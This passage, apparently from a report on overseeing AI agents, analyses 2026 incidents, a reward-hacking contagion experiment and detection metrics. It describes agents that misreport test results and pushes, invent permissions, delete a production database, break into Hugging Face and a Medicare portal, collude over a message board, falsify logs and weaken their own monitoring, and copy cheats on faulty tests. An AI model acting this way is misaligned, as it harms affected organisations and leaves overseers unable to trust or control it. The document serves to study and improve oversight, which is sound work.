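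Some of the agents' claims were unsupported. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

A model that checks claims may accept ones that the log does not support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. The model they had used as a checker accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 that they rejected. They had selected claims that simple matching could not settle, so these figures are weak evidence of how often reports are wrong in general. But they suggest that an AI supervisor should have to point to the supporting action before it accepts a claim.

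Errors can also enter while an agent is still working. When an agent runs out of working memory, it writes itself a summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports invented restrictions in 1.2% to 2.4% of such summaries and invented permissions in 0.1% to 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases looked only at summaries that a set of rules had flagged. An invented restriction mostly wastes time, but an invented permission could lead an agent to send refunds that Ben never approved, while its own notes appear to show that he did.

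Such errors would be easier to find if each claim linked to the log, as in Ana and Ben's shared picture. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about a result to the action that verified it, and marking results that no action verified. A note that Ben approved refunds should link to Ben's message. An alert should likewise open the trace at the step the supervisor objects to and show the steps before and after it.

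Links make spot checks much faster, though they do not guarantee good judgement, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their display of evidence. If following one link takes two minutes, an overseer could check one claim from each of 30 unflagged runs in an hour, which is less time than it takes to read two transcripts.

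## Incidents of 2026: how long people did not know what agents had done

Three incidents from 2026 left enough evidence to reconstruct when each failure began and when people recognised it. An agent deleted a company's database, test agents attacked another company, and an agent broke into an Australian government website. The people responsible for the agents recognised the deletion within a day, the attack after nine days and the break-in after almost two months.

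Each case involved two delays. The delay in noticing runs from an agent's action until someone responsible for the agent recognises what it did. The delay in telling runs from then until the people affected find out. Better monitoring can shorten only the delay in noticing, because the delay in telling depends on someone deciding to pass the news on and knowing whom to contact.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

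PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing changes. The agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single command.

People noticed quickly. The service went down for 30 hours, and the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly the next day. A faster alert would not have helped, because a person can read only about 37 words in nine seconds.

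The failure was at level 3, and it happened before the agent started work. Apparently nobody foresaw that an agent assigned to a test system could delete live data. Someone could have seen the risk only by checking the agent's permissions, and removing the unnecessary ones would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was watching.

PocketOS had its data back by 30 April, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Early accounts had overstated the damage. Tom's Hardware reported the loss of months of customer data, and the OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss.

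### Eight weeks of signals before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have been isolated from each other and from the internet began to cooperate. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report.

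| Date | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in an internal software service | No sign that anyone saw it |
| 26 May | Several were exchanging notes and reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team observed both |
| 27 June | They caused unusual activity on the internal network | An alert led responders to the test and its improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
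| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made the service crash | Responders found a serious compromise and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and started a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
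| 19 July | They gained more access inside OpenAI | An alert started an investigation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to notice what the agents had done, although some of its staff had seen relevant activity eight weeks earlier. It then told Hugging Face in less than a day and informed the public on 21 July.

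The kind of awareness that was missing changed over those weeks. In late May, a team perceived the notes and the internet access (level 1) but did not understand their wider significance. On 27 June, responders knew that the agents were using a message board but did not foresee where this could lead (level 3). On 5 July, responders treated the compromise as a security fault in one service. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but the agents' inclination to cooperate remained. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its importance, so this was also a failure of team awareness.

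After 8 July, the failure was at level 1. OpenAI acknowledges in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the monitors it uses to read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI has been improving its monitoring with knowledge of what happened. An alert also might not have been enough, since people received the one of 27 June and let the test continue.

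A new rule addresses that problem by making a pause the default. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but pausing a test usually only delays it.

The discovery was also partly luck. The alert of 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI that had not contributed to the attack. Without that alert, Hugging Face might have had to make the connection. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, which was also extensive. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the attacker, most of which failed.

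### A record too large to read

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

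The record contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a person would need weeks to read one of that length. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. These agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time, and the investigation would have been impossible without AI.

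The transcripts also lacked a basic detail, the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Without times, a trace can show what happened but not how long people took to notice.

Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Overseers need to know whether agents can alter a log before treating it as evidence independent of the agents' own reports.

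### Twelve weeks in Australia

A third incident began on 19 June with an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

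The government has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence:

| Stage | Date it ended | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
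| Cybersecurity staff there saw the email | 11 September | A day and a half |
| They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office heard | About 19 September | 4 days |

The delay in noticing was a level 1 failure. OpenAI had a record of the run all along, but nobody recognised the breach until the company searched billions of past runs. The failed attempt at the first agency might have served as a warning if a person or a monitor had been watching at the time.

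The delay in reporting the incident began inside OpenAI and continued after its email arrived. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, which the recipient's staff checked once a day. The email explained that a model had read files on the server, but it used the label "security vulnerability", which suggests a weakness that someone might use one day rather than one that an agent had already used. This may be partly why staff spent the next working days checking whether the weakness was real.

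Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The government now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

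A duty to report could eliminate most of the 29 days, but none of the 54. If the duty begins only when a company discovers a breach, it might discourage companies from searching old records. A duty to search them would avoid this, but would be much harder for a regulator to check.

The dates are less clear in another OpenAI incident, in which agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees' account is right, the delay was mainly in disclosing the incident rather than discovering it.

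In October, OpenAI also reported cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, which could make their later actions harder to notice.

### What one row per agent hides

Someone reading a single trace from the Hugging Face attack might have seen an agent straying from its task, but could not have seen how many other agents were doing the same. In November, an experiment showed how misbehaviour can pass between agents that read each other's work.

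Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round of work. In the experiments with the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

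In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

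The rates depend on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the networks used the same model, and in a smaller experiment Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The comparison between neighbours cannot by itself prove that one agent influenced another. The smaller experiments are better evidence of influence because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

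A status board with one row per agent would badly mislead an overseer here. Agents that cheat pass the faulty test, so their rows would turn green, while agents that submit correct code would fail and turn red. As cheating spread, more rows would turn green each round. An overseer who opened one green row might catch that agent, but would not learn which others had read its code. Searching for copied code might not help either, since in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own version.

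Even an accurate count of cheaters can hide the spread. Suppose 26 of 250 agents cheat, or about 10%. If 22 of them are among 50 agents that had read a cheater's work, and four are among the other 200, the rates are 44% and 2%. If the cheating had nothing to do with reading, both rates would be around 10%. The total is the same in both cases, so the overseer needs to see

spread ratio = rate among exposed agents / rate among unexposed agents.

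Here it is 22, whereas without any spread it would be close to 1.

### A view of the whole fleet

Software has to record which agents have read whose work to calculate this ratio. A fleet view could draw these links as a map, colour the agents that showed a particular behaviour, and let the overseer replay how the map changed. Cheating that spread between linked agents would appear as a growing patch, and cheating that arose separately as scattered dots.

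A patch can also have a common cause, since agents that read each other's work may all be cheating because they are on the same broken task. In the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of 898 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Grouping agents by task would have pointed to those tasks. Overseers can fix a broken task by withdrawing it, whereas a spreading habit requires warnings or fewer links between agents. Calculating the ratio separately for each task would help overseers tell which problem they have.

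Agents that are supposed to be isolated are easier to oversee, because any link between them is suspicious. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined it. A simple chart of how many agents were writing to each shared service would have shown this about two and a half days before the first break-in. By the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board had taken part, though some refused.

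Spotting the spread early matters because warnings work best before a cheat has gained approval. In one of Vaid's experiments, after a teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats visible, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. An overseer who finds a cheat therefore needs a list of every agent that has read it. Removing the cheat from view might also help, though Vaid leaves this to future research.

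None of this works unless someone knows which behaviour to look for. Vaid had a program to detect cheating, and in the first experiment 22% of the cases it flagged were not cheating. Real fleets of agents will develop behaviours that nobody has written a detector for. Testing each agent alone will not reveal all of them because, as Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, safety in single agents often does not carry over to groups.

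### Time to detection, and the incidents it leaves out

Time to detection measures oversight by how long people take to notice an incident. The result depends on which start and end dates they choose. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. That was 69 days after the first note, 55 after the agents reached the internet, 12 after they regained access and nine after the first break-in. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives the delay as a week, which fits a count from the end of the attack. A company that wants to compare incidents should choose the starting point in advance.

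The number of days also means little unless we know how much time people had to prevent the damage. OpenAI had about three days to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, while PocketOS had nine seconds. The share of incidents that overseers stop before the damage is done may therefore be a better measure than the average delay.

A harder problem is that incidents nobody has noticed have no detection time, so they drop out of the average. Suppose a company's agents cause 40 incidents. People notice 20 of them after two days and ten after 60 days, and never notice the other ten. The average for the 30 known incidents is

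(20 × 2 + 10 × 60) / 30 ≈ 21 days.

The average detection time improves when oversight gets worse. It falls to two days if the company stops searching old records and never finds the ten slow cases, and rises to 66 if the company searches harder and finds the last ten after 200 days. OpenAI's search of past runs had the same effect as the harder search, since without it the Medicare breach might still be undetected.

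Public counts have a similar bias. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. A developer may have few known incidents because its agents behave well, its monitoring is poor or it does not publish what it finds.

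Planted incidents, like the canaries that test reviewers, avoid part of this bias. The company can report, for example, that overseers found 60% within a day and had still not found 25% after 90 days. The result applies only to the kinds of incident that someone thought to plant.

For real incidents, two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. If live monitoring finds n₁ incidents, a later review finds n₂, and m of them appear in both lists, the total is approximately

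N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 20 incidents from monitoring, 15 from the review and 10 in both, the estimated total is 30. The company already knows of 25, so about five remain unnoticed. The method assumes that finding an incident in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. That is doubtful if both searches use the same traces, because both would miss an incident that left no clear trace. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.
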